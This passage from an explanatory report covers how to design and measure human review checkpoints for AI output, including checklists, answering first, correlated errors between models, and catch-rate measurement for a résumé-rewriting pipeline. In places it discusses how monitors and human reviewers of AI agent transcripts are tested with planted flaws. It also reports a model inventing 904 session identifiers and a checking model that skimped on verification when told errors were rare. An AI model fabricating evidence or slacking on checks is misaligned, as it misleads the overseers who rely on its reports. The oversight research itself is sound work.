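The check on the edit costs almost six times what it saves, while the check on the deletion saves more than 30 times its cost. Even at the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the deletion check would save about $54, which is still more than it costs.

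A check that is worth its cost can still leave a lot of risk. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the expected loss from the rest is $160 per deletion. If the company instead kept deleted records for a month, so that a mistake cost only $200 to repair, the expected loss would fall to $4 without any review. The check would then no longer be worth doing, because it would cost $7.45 and save $2.40.

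The two decisions may also affect each other if the same person makes both. Refusals among Anthropic's testers dropped from about 17% to 5%. If long runs of prompts caused that drop, asking for approval of 50 harmless edits would reduce the expected saving from a later deletion check from $68 to $20. Spread over the 50 edits, that $48 loss adds almost a dollar to the cost of each prompt, nearly four times the value of the 15 seconds it takes to answer.

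## Which designs help a reviewer catch more?

After deciding where to put a checkpoint, a team still has to choose what the reviewer sees and what they must do before approving. Changing a form or a screen usually costs much less than paying a second reviewer. But some tests of such changes measure only speed or satisfaction, which can improve without reviewers catching more errors.

### Specific questions on a checklist

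A reviewer who is asked only to "check this" has to work out what might be wrong. In the experiment with silent defects in Python code, most people who missed a defect had done extra checks, but not for that defect. A list of specific questions gives the reviewer some possible errors to look for from the start.

Hospital researchers ran a simulation with ten chemotherapy nurses and counted the errors they caught. Each nurse checked seven infusion pumps with an old checklist and seven with a new one, while actors playing patients interrupted them. The new checklist included an instruction to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with the drug label. For errors in the doctor's order, such as an inappropriate dose, it had only a general reminder to stop and consider whether the order made sense.

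| Type of error | Change to the checklist | Caught with old | Caught with new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Specific instruction added | 15% | 80% |
| Drug label doesn't match the order | None | 45% | 60% |
| Pump programmed wrongly | Items reordered | 90% | 80% |
| Order itself inappropriate | General reminder added | 0% | 0% |

The armband instruction made a very large difference. The old form already had the rule in a line at the top, but the researchers had watched nurses on the real unit skip that line. The general reminder had no effect, and nurses missed every inappropriate order with either checklist. The changes in the two middle rows could be due to chance.

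The published catch rates, 38% with the old checklist and 55% with the new one, give each type of error equal weight. If every individual error counts equally instead, the rate rose only from about half to 58%, because pump errors were the most common and nurses already caught most of them with the old checklist. A specific question can help reviewers a lot in catching the error it asks about, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch others.

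Checklists therefore suit errors that a reviewer can find by comparing two documents. A reviewer can answer "Is every certificate in the new résumé also in the original?" that way, but "Is this résumé accurate?" is closer to the reminder that failed. Takano's reviewer also did best when going through the advertisement's requirements one by one. But people sometimes skip items. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 48% of staff completed the dosage item of the double-check, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other six.

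### An answer before the model's answer

Seeing the model's answer first primes the reviewer, so an obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own answer beforehand. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can continue. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations, compared with simply explaining the recommendations. However, people tended to do better with the designs they liked less, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

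A newer trial with an LLM, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), found no overall benefit from answering first. In the trial, 70 doctors worked through cases based on real patients. Some could consult a customised GPT-4 from the start, while others wrote their own answers first and revised them after seeing the model's. The doctors who had the model from the start scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the model from the start did 8.9% better.

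Answering first may still protect against errors. The model alone scored about as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial measured the quality of the doctors' answers but did not separate out the cases in which the model was wrong, where answering first should matter most.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues does allow that comparison. The physicians in it always answered first, yet when the LLM was wrong, they ended with fewer correct answers than they started with. The chemotherapy researchers reordered their checklist so that the second nurse would copy the pump's settings before looking at the prescription, but nurses caught no more pump errors. The researchers concluded that nurses might still see what they expected to see, but at a later step, when they compared their copy with the prescription.

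The person's answer can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. Its "independent" list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of 29 cases where it had received that answer, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where it had not. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in models that grade work after seeing earlier scores. Software that needs a second opinion from a model should therefore withhold the first, because telling the model to ignore it may not work.

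### Questions about the model's plan

Reviewers can also answer a question about the model's reasoning before they approve its work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to pick a step and identify the assumption behind it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

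The researchers checked whether people's written feedback identified the errors. The group that identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two based on user feedback would pick the one whose users accepted flawed work more often.

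A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw results. It ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order, with the assumptions group giving the least accurate feedback, and it makes the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without. Both reversals would happen if the statistical model had accidentally predicted wrong feedback instead of right feedback. If so, the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions question even over no question. As published, though, the experiment doesn't show that either question beats a plain button.

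### Source passages without a verdict

Links between claims and sources make errors easier to see and save the reviewer a search. But Grunde-McLaughlin's interface, which linked each checklist item to the agent's record of its work, raised people's confidence in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors. A larger series of experiments suggests that showing the machine's verdict next to the evidence may be part of the reason.

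In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, written out its reasoning and given a verdict. Different groups of about 70 raters saw different parts of this material. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident.

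Raters without help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, judged 73.3% correctly. They did better than raters without help when the verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict judged 86% correctly when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong.

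Once raters had gained practice, quotations no longer made a detectable difference to their accuracy. In a later round, raters without help judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The full display with a verdict and a confidence score now made raters less accurate than no help. For someone who reviews résumés every day, source links may mainly save time.

Highlighting the model's changes should help reviewers catch omissions, which are hard to see by rereading the new text. If the model changes "basic Spanish" to "Spanish", marking the deleted word shows the reviewer where to look. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested by counting the errors reviewers catch. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of labels that mark code as LLM-written, the researchers planted faults but deliberately did not measure whether reviewers found them.

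### Code before people

Reviewers don't need to look for errors that a program can always find. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a pipeline at Disney that looks for reasons why a streaming service recommends the wrong programmes, then proposes changes for engineers to review. In one early run, a model supported its findings with 904 invented session identifiers, attached to the names of real collections. An engineer could not have recognised them by reading. A few lines of code now remove any identifier that is not in the input data, and another check rejects proposals that refer to files that don't exist.

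These checks don't establish whether a real session supports the finding it is attached to, so the engineers still have to judge that from the raw evidence. The paper doesn't measure how many errors the engineers catch, or whether they catch more now that the invented identifiers are gone.

*Beyond LLM Judge* does count errors, though not those caught by people. In it, Mei and Douglas (2026) translate formulas from a mathematical reference work into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A proof in Lean can be perfectly valid and still prove the wrong statement, if the translation changed a sign or a condition. Mei and Douglas combined LLM judges with mechanical checks, one of which puts numbers into both sides of a formula to see whether they agree. They compared this combination with a single LLM judge on 471 statements:

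| | GPT-5.5 as judge | Combined checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements accepted | 28 of 289 | 5 of 289 |
| Right statements flagged | 32 of 182 | 82 of 182 |

The combination caught 23 more errors but raised 50 more false alarms. Some of the gain came from additional LLM checks, and the test set included past errors from the same project, which had shaped the checks. But the numerical check also flagged 76 of 400 problems from outside the project, and all 76 had real defects, including 41 that the dataset's creators had labelled correct.

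One of those problems implied that some constant *C* makes |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|² for every small number *z*. No such constant exists, because dividing by |*z*|² gives *C* ≥ 1/|*z*|, which grows without limit as *z* approaches zero. The Lean version was a faithful translation of this false claim, and every LLM judge accepted it.

In this pipeline, people handle the cases that the automatic checks and an auditing agent can't resolve, and only a person can approve a statement that fails a check. The amount of work left for people depends on the subject. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for railway signalling data, in which a model drafts the rules, a solver applies them and a person confirms the results. Only 43 of the 147 rules that Lecomte and Germain took from the official specifications can be checked with the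 track data they have. They have not yet published results from the human review.

Hospitals divide the work in much the same way. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices thinks barcode scanning may be more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the patient, drug and dose, but that an independent double-check may be better for catching a wrongly programmed pump.

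A team can also use a model's confidence to decide what people see, but this is riskier than a deterministic check. Jain and colleagues used the raters' majority verdicts for the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least sure, and the AI's verdicts for the rest. The combined verdicts were correct for 89.3% of the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280. A team that showed people only those 280 would miss the other errors, about 125, because the AI was confident about them.

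### Fewer and larger decisions

Asking for approval less often should reduce habituation and leave more time for each decision. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts, but that doesn't show they catch more errors in plans. A proper test would show the same error to some people in a plan and to others in a single command, and none of the experiments described here did that.

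Reviewers can also easily approve a flawed plan. The flawed plans in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues had only six steps, yet people's feedback was less accurate on tasks with a planted error than on those without one. And approving a plan can't catch mistakes that the agent makes later, such as choosing the wrong flight. A sensible compromise is to review the plan once, let reversible steps run, and ask again before anything irreversible. The argument for this compromise is based more on the burden of interruptions than on measured catch rates.

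### A second model as the checker

Unlike a human reviewer, a second model doesn't get tired, and it can check work very well. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test. But a model is a poor check on another model if both make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a team can't rely on better models to avoid shared errors.

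Newer results support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

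For a checker that answers the question itself and raises an alarm when the answers differ,

P(error passes) = P(checker also wrong) × P(same wrong answer if both are wrong),

where both probabilities apply to questions that the first model got wrong. Suppose the checker is wrong on half of those questions. If the two models share a wrong answer 60% of the time, 30% of the errors pass. At 87%, about 44% pass.

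Some measurements probably overstate how much models' errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of models from different companies. They defined an error as the difference from one human rating, so any quirk in that rating counts as an error shared by all the models.

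A different model is still a better checker than the model that produced the work. *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of data labelling, got better results when one model criticised another's labels than when a model criticised its own. Giving the checker different information should also help. In one of Mei and Douglas's checks, a model sees only the Lean code, with the comments removed, and translates it into plain English. Another model compares the translation with the source. Neither sees the explanation, from the model that wrote the code, of what the code is supposed to mean.

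### When the reviewer reads the model's criticism

A model's criticism can help a person find errors or give them something new to defer to. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 programmers who looked for planted problems in short programs. For some of these, the programmers started from a code review written by GPT-4. They kept 89% of its points on average and mostly commented on the same parts of the code. Compared with working alone, starting from the review increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones, and it saved no time.

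GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would find more problems. A better critic may improve the result without reducing the reviewer's work. In another part of the experiment, programmers who received a review listing every planted problem took as long as programmers with no help, because they had to understand and verify each point. A better critic may also make reviewers less likely to look beyond the points it lists.

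Showing the criticism after the reviewer has finished would avoid steering their first reading. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people more when shown before the reviews than after. But that experiment measured opinions, not error detection, and the results on answering first are a reason not to expect too much from changing the order.

### A checkpoint for the résumé pipeline

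The interview service can combine these results in a checkpoint right after the model rewrites the résumé. The model's prompt already contains Takano's guardrail against unsupported claims. Before anyone reads the new résumé, a program compares every employer, date, number and certificate in it with the original. The program flags "Certified project manager" because the original mentions no certificate, and sends the line back for removal unless the candidate can confirm it.

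The reviewer then opens the original résumé and the job advertisement, but not the rewrite. For each requirement in the advertisement, they note whether the original meets it and copy the words that show this. After they finish, the rewrite appears beside the original, with additions and deletions marked and each changed claim linked to the passage it came from. The screen shows no confidence score, green tick or explanation from the model.

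Before approving, the reviewer has to answer four questions in writing:

1. Which words in the original support each new or changed claim?
2. Has any role or responsibility grown, for example from "coordinated" to "led"?
3. Has a limiting word such as "basic" disappeared?
4. Has the rewrite merged two jobs or careers into one?

If nothing in the original supports a claim, the reviewer writes "none" and either deletes the claim or asks the candidate about it. Keeping this record takes longer than clicking "approve", but it makes the reviewer compare the two documents, and it covers the errors that Takano's reviewer most often left in. Step two of the pipeline can't start until the reviewer has saved the corrected text.

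After the reviewer has saved their answers, a model from a different company flags claims as unsupported. It receives the original and the rewrite, but not the reviewer's answers. The reviewer then looks at any claim where their answer differs from the model's.

A second person gets the claims that remain in dispute, any claim that the reviewer marked as unsure, and every qualification that an employer might rely on for safety, such as a nursing licence. They see both versions of each claim, but neither the reviewer's verdict nor the model's. The safety qualifications are always included because the other claims are sent on only if somebody has a doubt. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that, with eye scans, sending disagreements to another reader can't correct a mistake that the AI and the human readers share.

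Nobody has tested this checkpoint as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Part of the checkpoint | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Guardrail in the prompt | Tested on résumés, with a large drop in errors |
| Comparison by code | Tested on mathematical statements, not on résumés |
| Reviewer reads the original first | Answering first tested with doctors, with no overall gain |
| Marked additions and deletions | Not tested for errors caught |
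| Source passages without a verdict | Tested in fact-checking, with a small gain that faded with practice |
| Specific questions | Tested with nurses, with a large gain for one type of error |
| Written answers before approval | Inferred from hospitals, where staff skip items |
| Second model's list shown last | Order not tested for errors caught; a list shown first revealed no more serious errors in code |
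| Second person without the first verdict | Inferred from hospitals, where independent double-checks caught more in a simulation |

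## How can one measure whether a checkpoint works?

A team that installs the résumé checkpoint will have to measure for itself the share of errors the checkpoint catches. The service will log approval rates, sign-offs and review times from the first day, but these don't give a catch rate because they don't include the total number of errors there were to catch.

### What an approval rate leaves out

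Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 30 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects 30 at random without reading them.

| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions rejected | 30 | 1 |
| Harmful actions approved | 0 | 29 |
| Safe actions rejected | 0 | 29 |
| Safe actions approved | 970 | 941 |
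| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |

The approval rate becomes a little more useful once the team knows how often the agent is wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer who rejected 30 caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that models build and test, recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An override rate below the error rate means the reviewer missed some errors, but a higher one isn't evidence of good review, since the reviewer may have rejected the wrong actions.

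Completed sign-offs don't show whether a checkpoint works either. Takano once confirmed a résumé without editing it, and readers know this only because Takano recorded it in a memo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure, since people in the silent-defect experiment were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for behavioral and physical signs of good checking. Typing speed, deletions, cursor movement, eye movements, and heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Participants did pause more on tasks where they fixed the defect, going without typing for 62% of the time, compared with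 43% where they missed it. They were probably reading or thinking during these pauses, but a company that rewarded long pauses would also reward reviewers who weren't working.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, sets out steps that also suit a human reviewer. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, makes one known change, and records the reviewer's time and access to information. Making only one change matters because a reviewer who rejects a résumé with three planted errors may have noticed just one.

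The protocol also compares a neutral request with an explicit request to look for errors. A team could plant the same false certificate in ordinary work for some reviewers and in an announced audit for others. If only the second group finds it, the first group probably wasn't paying enough attention. If neither group finds it, the reviewers may lack the source document or the knowledge they need, and telling them to concentrate won't help.

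Realistic errors are hard to invent. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed seeding software with errors to estimate how many real ones remained. Suppose a tester finds 15 of 20 seeded errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, the 12 are three-quarters of the total, so there were 16 real errors and four remain. But if the tester catches only half of the real errors, there were 24 and 12 remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) recounts a 1984 objection that seeded errors are much easier to find than real ones.

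A better source of errors to plant is the pipeline's own history. In the experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed, researchers put real mistakes back into documents, using ones that the original writers had made or that were discovered later in development. The interview service could do the same with false claims from old drafts. These would still lean towards errors that are easier to find, because they would include only errors that someone had already caught.

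A seeded error must also look like the rest of the work. If a manager types a false claim into a résumé, it may stand out from the model's prose, and if seeded errors always arrive on Monday, reviewers will soon learn to expect them. Reviewers can know that the service plants errors, as long as they don't know when.

Seeds must also be harmless. Anthropic changed only the text of the approval prompt, so nothing dangerous could run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes a similar test in which the proposals are wrong in some important way but benign, and software blocks them before they take effect. A résumé needs more care because the next step will use it. Whatever the reviewer decides, the software should restore the clean version and send it for an ordinary review. Step two should also refuse any résumé that still contains a planted claim. A deterministic check can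 guarantee this if the service keeps a list of its seeds.

What a test with planted flaws measures depends on where the flaws are inserted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flaws in the work of AI agents inside the companies that develop them, and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50, so a flaw planted in an agent's work would almost never reach a person unless automatic filtering selected it. To test the reviewers themselves, the company would have to insert flaws directly into the transcripts they read. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of these reviewers, although outside researchers have tested some of the monitors by planting flaws.

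### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection adds an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When screeners report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, they must examine the bag again without the projected image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores are too low.

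*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took over four years. The system projected threats onto 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test.

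The scores therefore help tell good screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners detected a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would stop 90% of real weapons. Some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 24% of the images as having visible artefacts.

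A catch rate can depend heavily on how hard the errors are to find. In the covert tests, the odds of finding an item in the hardest group were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. A team that chooses which errors to plant could get almost any catch rate by varying their difficulty, so it should fix the mix of errors before the test and report the results for each type.

Comparing individual reviewers takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability and not luck. A common minimum is 0.7, and they recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.7 took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

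*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Based on the first half-year's figures, 12 images would give a reliability of only 0.23. If a manager ranked résumé reviewers on 12 seeds each, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

The number of images needed rose because average scores rose to around 90%, which left less room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have come to recognise the images, since each of the airport's libraries held about 1,000 and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. At a résumé service with 20 planted claims, reviewers could come to recognise the claims within weeks.

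The airport's system also had no usable count of false alarms, which a seeding programme has to measure separately.

Finally, screeners see threats much more often with the projections than without them. Airports do this partly to counter the low-prevalence effect. If 1% of résumés contain a false licence and the service plants one in another 3%, reviewers see four times as many as they otherwise would. The measured catch rate may well fall if the planting stops. A team could estimate the effect by planting errors in 1% of résumés in randomly chosen weeks and in 4% in the others. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, which also tends to make the measured rate too high.

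### Runs with and without the checkpoint

Seeding measures what a reviewer finds, but not how much the checkpoint improves the finished work. To measure that, a team can randomly assign each run to go through the checkpoint or skip it, then have auditors who don't know which runs were checked count the errors in the final output. Unlike seeding, this design accounts for errors that later steps would have fixed anyway and for good work that reviewers make worse.

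Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends the same blind audit for work done with and without an AI tool. Lijo then calculates the cost per error at which the decision changes. The method carries over directly to checkpoints. If dropping a checkpoint saves 18 minutes per item and lets through three more faulty items in every 100, the break-even cost is

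18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes per faulty item.

The team should drop the checkpoint only if a faulty item causes less than ten hours of trouble. To decide, its members need to agree only on whether the number of hours is below ten, not on the exact number.

A weakness of this experiment is that some runs go without review. If an error could hurt someone, the audit has to happen before the work goes out, which makes the experiment slow and expensive. Blinding the auditors also takes effort, because a reviewer's comments or tracked changes would reveal which runs had a checkpoint. If reviewers can refuse work outright, the team has to count refusals separately instead of scoring them as successes.

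Auditors make mistakes too. The three experts who judged the automated social-science papers for Zhu and colleagues had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random mistakes make a checkpoint look less useful than it is. If auditors misjudge one run in ten in each direction, true failure rates of 20% and 10% will appear as 26% and 18%, so the measured benefit will be eight points instead of ten.

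These experiments also need more runs than people tend to expect. The smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues had 40 runs with gates and 40 without. They would have needed about 95 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one they saw, at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting that a checkpoint cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5%, a team needs about 435 runs in each group.

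### Before and after review

Comparing copies of a run's output saved before and after the checkpoint prevents differences between runs from distorting the result. An independent judge counts the errors in both copies, as in Takano's experiment. The judge should see the copies in random order, with no sign of which one a person has edited.

The judge also has to match the errors one by one. The drop of 244 unsupported claims in Takano's experiment is a net figure, so if the reviewer had added ten new unsupported claims, they would have removed 254. Takano's count of one introduced error covers only résumés that were clean before review.

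Mistakes by the judge can make a reviewer look better or worse than they are. Suppose the judge reports 100 errors, but ten of them are correct text, and the reviewer fixes 60 of the other 90. The apparent catch rate is 60%, although the reviewer fixed 67% of the real errors on the list. If the judge and the reviewer both missed another 30 errors, the true catch rate is 60 out of 120, or 50%.

Testing the judge on clean work as well as faulty work is therefore worthwhile. On Takano's sample of 20 résumés, the judging model correctly flagged 15 of the 16 that had errors, but also flagged one of the four that had none. Four clean résumés are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. That rate matters more as the pipeline improves, because false alarms can make up a large share of the errors reported in mostly clean work. For some of the résumés, Takano was checking the judge's verdict on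 Takano's own review, so a different person should check the judge.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture-recapture needs only two reviewers who work separately, while the three methods so far all need someone who knows the right answers. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. When the method is used to count errors, the second reviewer's list serves as the second catch.

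Say that reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. A found 18 of B's 24, or 75%. If A is just as good at finding the errors that B missed, A's 30 are 75% of all errors, so the total is 40. In general,

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40.

| | B found | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found | 18 | 12 | 30 |
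| A missed | 6 | 4 (estimate) | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Together they found 36 different errors, so an estimated four got past both.

Someone has to clean up the lists before calculating the estimate. Two reviewers may describe the same error in different words, which would make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. False alarms also distort the estimate. If four of the 12 errors that only A reported turn out to be correct text, the estimated total drops from 40 to about 35.

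Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because the lists don't show them. If the work contained another 20 errors that neither reviewer could see, the lists would be the same. The formula would still estimate 40 errors when there were really 60, and 24 would remain instead of four.

The 2026 trial with pairs of nurses suggests how large this bias could be. One nurse caught 66.3% of errors, and a pair caught 77.7%. If each nurse checked as well in a pair as alone, both members of a pair caught the same 54.9% of errors (66.3 + 66.3 − 77.7). For every 100 errors, capture-recapture would then give an estimated total of about 80 (66.3² / 54.9), implying that the pair missed about two when they actually missed 22.

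Briand and colleagues tested the method using inspections by professionals at NASA of requirements documents that each contained 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of a given size from each document's inspectors and compared several versions of the formula. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to be useful, and one of the better versions for teams of three was typically 27% too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and attribute them to assumptions that don't fully hold in software development.

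Teams of four or five did better with a version that accounts for the fact that some defects are harder to find than others. Few companies will assign four people to one checkpoint, but a team could do so for a small sample of its work.

Two reviewers may still be enough for a simpler decision, such as whether to check the work again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections and found that the estimate led to better decisions than never re-inspecting. The version that worked best is a correction for small numbers by Chapman:

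estimated total = (A's errors + 1) × (B's errors + 1) / (shared errors + 1) − 1.

For the lists of 30 and 24, it makes almost no difference (39.8 instead of 40). But if A finds five errors, B finds four and they share only one, it lowers the estimate from 20 to 14.

Estimates of missed errors are usually too low, so a low estimate is not reassuring, but a high one is a good reason to look again. An estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise, for example if one checks dates and the other checks job titles, because they will find few of the same errors however well they work.

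### How many errors are enough

For a catch rate near *p*, the number of seeded errors needed to measure it to within a margin *E*, with 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*².

With *p* = 0.5 and *E* = 0.1, this gives 96. Halving the margin takes four times as many:

| Seeded errors | 95% interval if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|
| 24 | 31% to 69% |
| 96 | 40% to 60% |
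| 384 | 45% to 55% |

For Anthropic's result of 143 refusals out of 1,053, the interval runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%.

Each of those 1,053 results came from a different person. A company with four reviewers would have to give each of them 24 seeds to reach 96, and results from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between two results from one person is 0.1, the 96 seeds carry about as much information as

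96 / (1 + 23 × 0.1) = 29

seeds from 29 different people, and the margin grows from 10 points to 18. More seeds per person help only a little. For conclusions about reviewers in general, the company would need more reviewers.

Even a reviewer who catches all 30 seeded errors could have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

### A measurement plan for the résumé service

Suppose the interview service handles 2,000 résumés a month. Reviewers spend six minutes on each and work in sessions of 60. The figures in this plan are invented unless credited to a source.

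For three months, the service plants one error in each of 3% of résumés, or 180 errors in all. The errors come from old drafts. Half are severe, such as a false nursing licence, and half are minor, such as a missing "basic". The service randomly assigns half of the errors to the first 20 résumés of a session and half to the last 20. With 90 errors in each position, each catch rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, or more if results from the same reviewer are alike. Random placement avoids the selection problem in Anthropic's figures for long sessions.

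The service also saves 200 randomly chosen résumés before and after review, leaving out those with planted errors. Two auditors compare both versions with the original résumé and, where necessary, ask the candidate. They might find this:

| Severity | Errors before review | Removed | Left in | Introduced by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Minor | 80 | 44 | 36 | 4 |

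The catch rate for severe errors is 80%, but the sample has only 20 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. The planted errors are meant to narrow this interval by enlarging the sample. The auditors also count false rejections. If reviewers deleted 40 correct claims along with 60 errors, candidates lost two true statements for every three errors removed.

Reviewing 200 résumés took 1,200 minutes, or 20 minutes per error caught and 75 per severe error. The time per error needs to be reported with the number of errors missed, because careless reviewing can lower it. Reviewers who spent two minutes on each résumé and caught 30 errors would need only 13 minutes per error, but they would miss 70 errors instead of 40. In an experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo produced this kind of speed-up by telling a model that the briefs it was checking had a tenth of their true error rate.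 The model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

Before the three months begin, the team writes down what it will do with the results. Otherwise, both supporters and critics of the checkpoint can find a number that supports their view.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer than 70% of severe seeded errors | Change what they see or must answer, then measure again |
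| Catch rate is at least 15 points lower late in the session | Limit sessions to 40 résumés |
| Reviewers delete more correct claims than errors | Require them to ask the candidate before deleting |
| Severe errors before review fall below the break-even rate | Remove the checkpoint and keep auditing a sample |

Lijo's model of checking supplies a break-even rate for the last row. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains an error and κ (kappa) the average number of minutes it takes to find one that is there. One minute of checking then finds an error with probability of about *q*/κ. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes, where *c* is the time needed to deal with the error later and *R* the time needed to repair it now. A minute of checking is worth spending only if it saves more than a minute, so checking pays when

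*q* > κ / (*c* − *R*).

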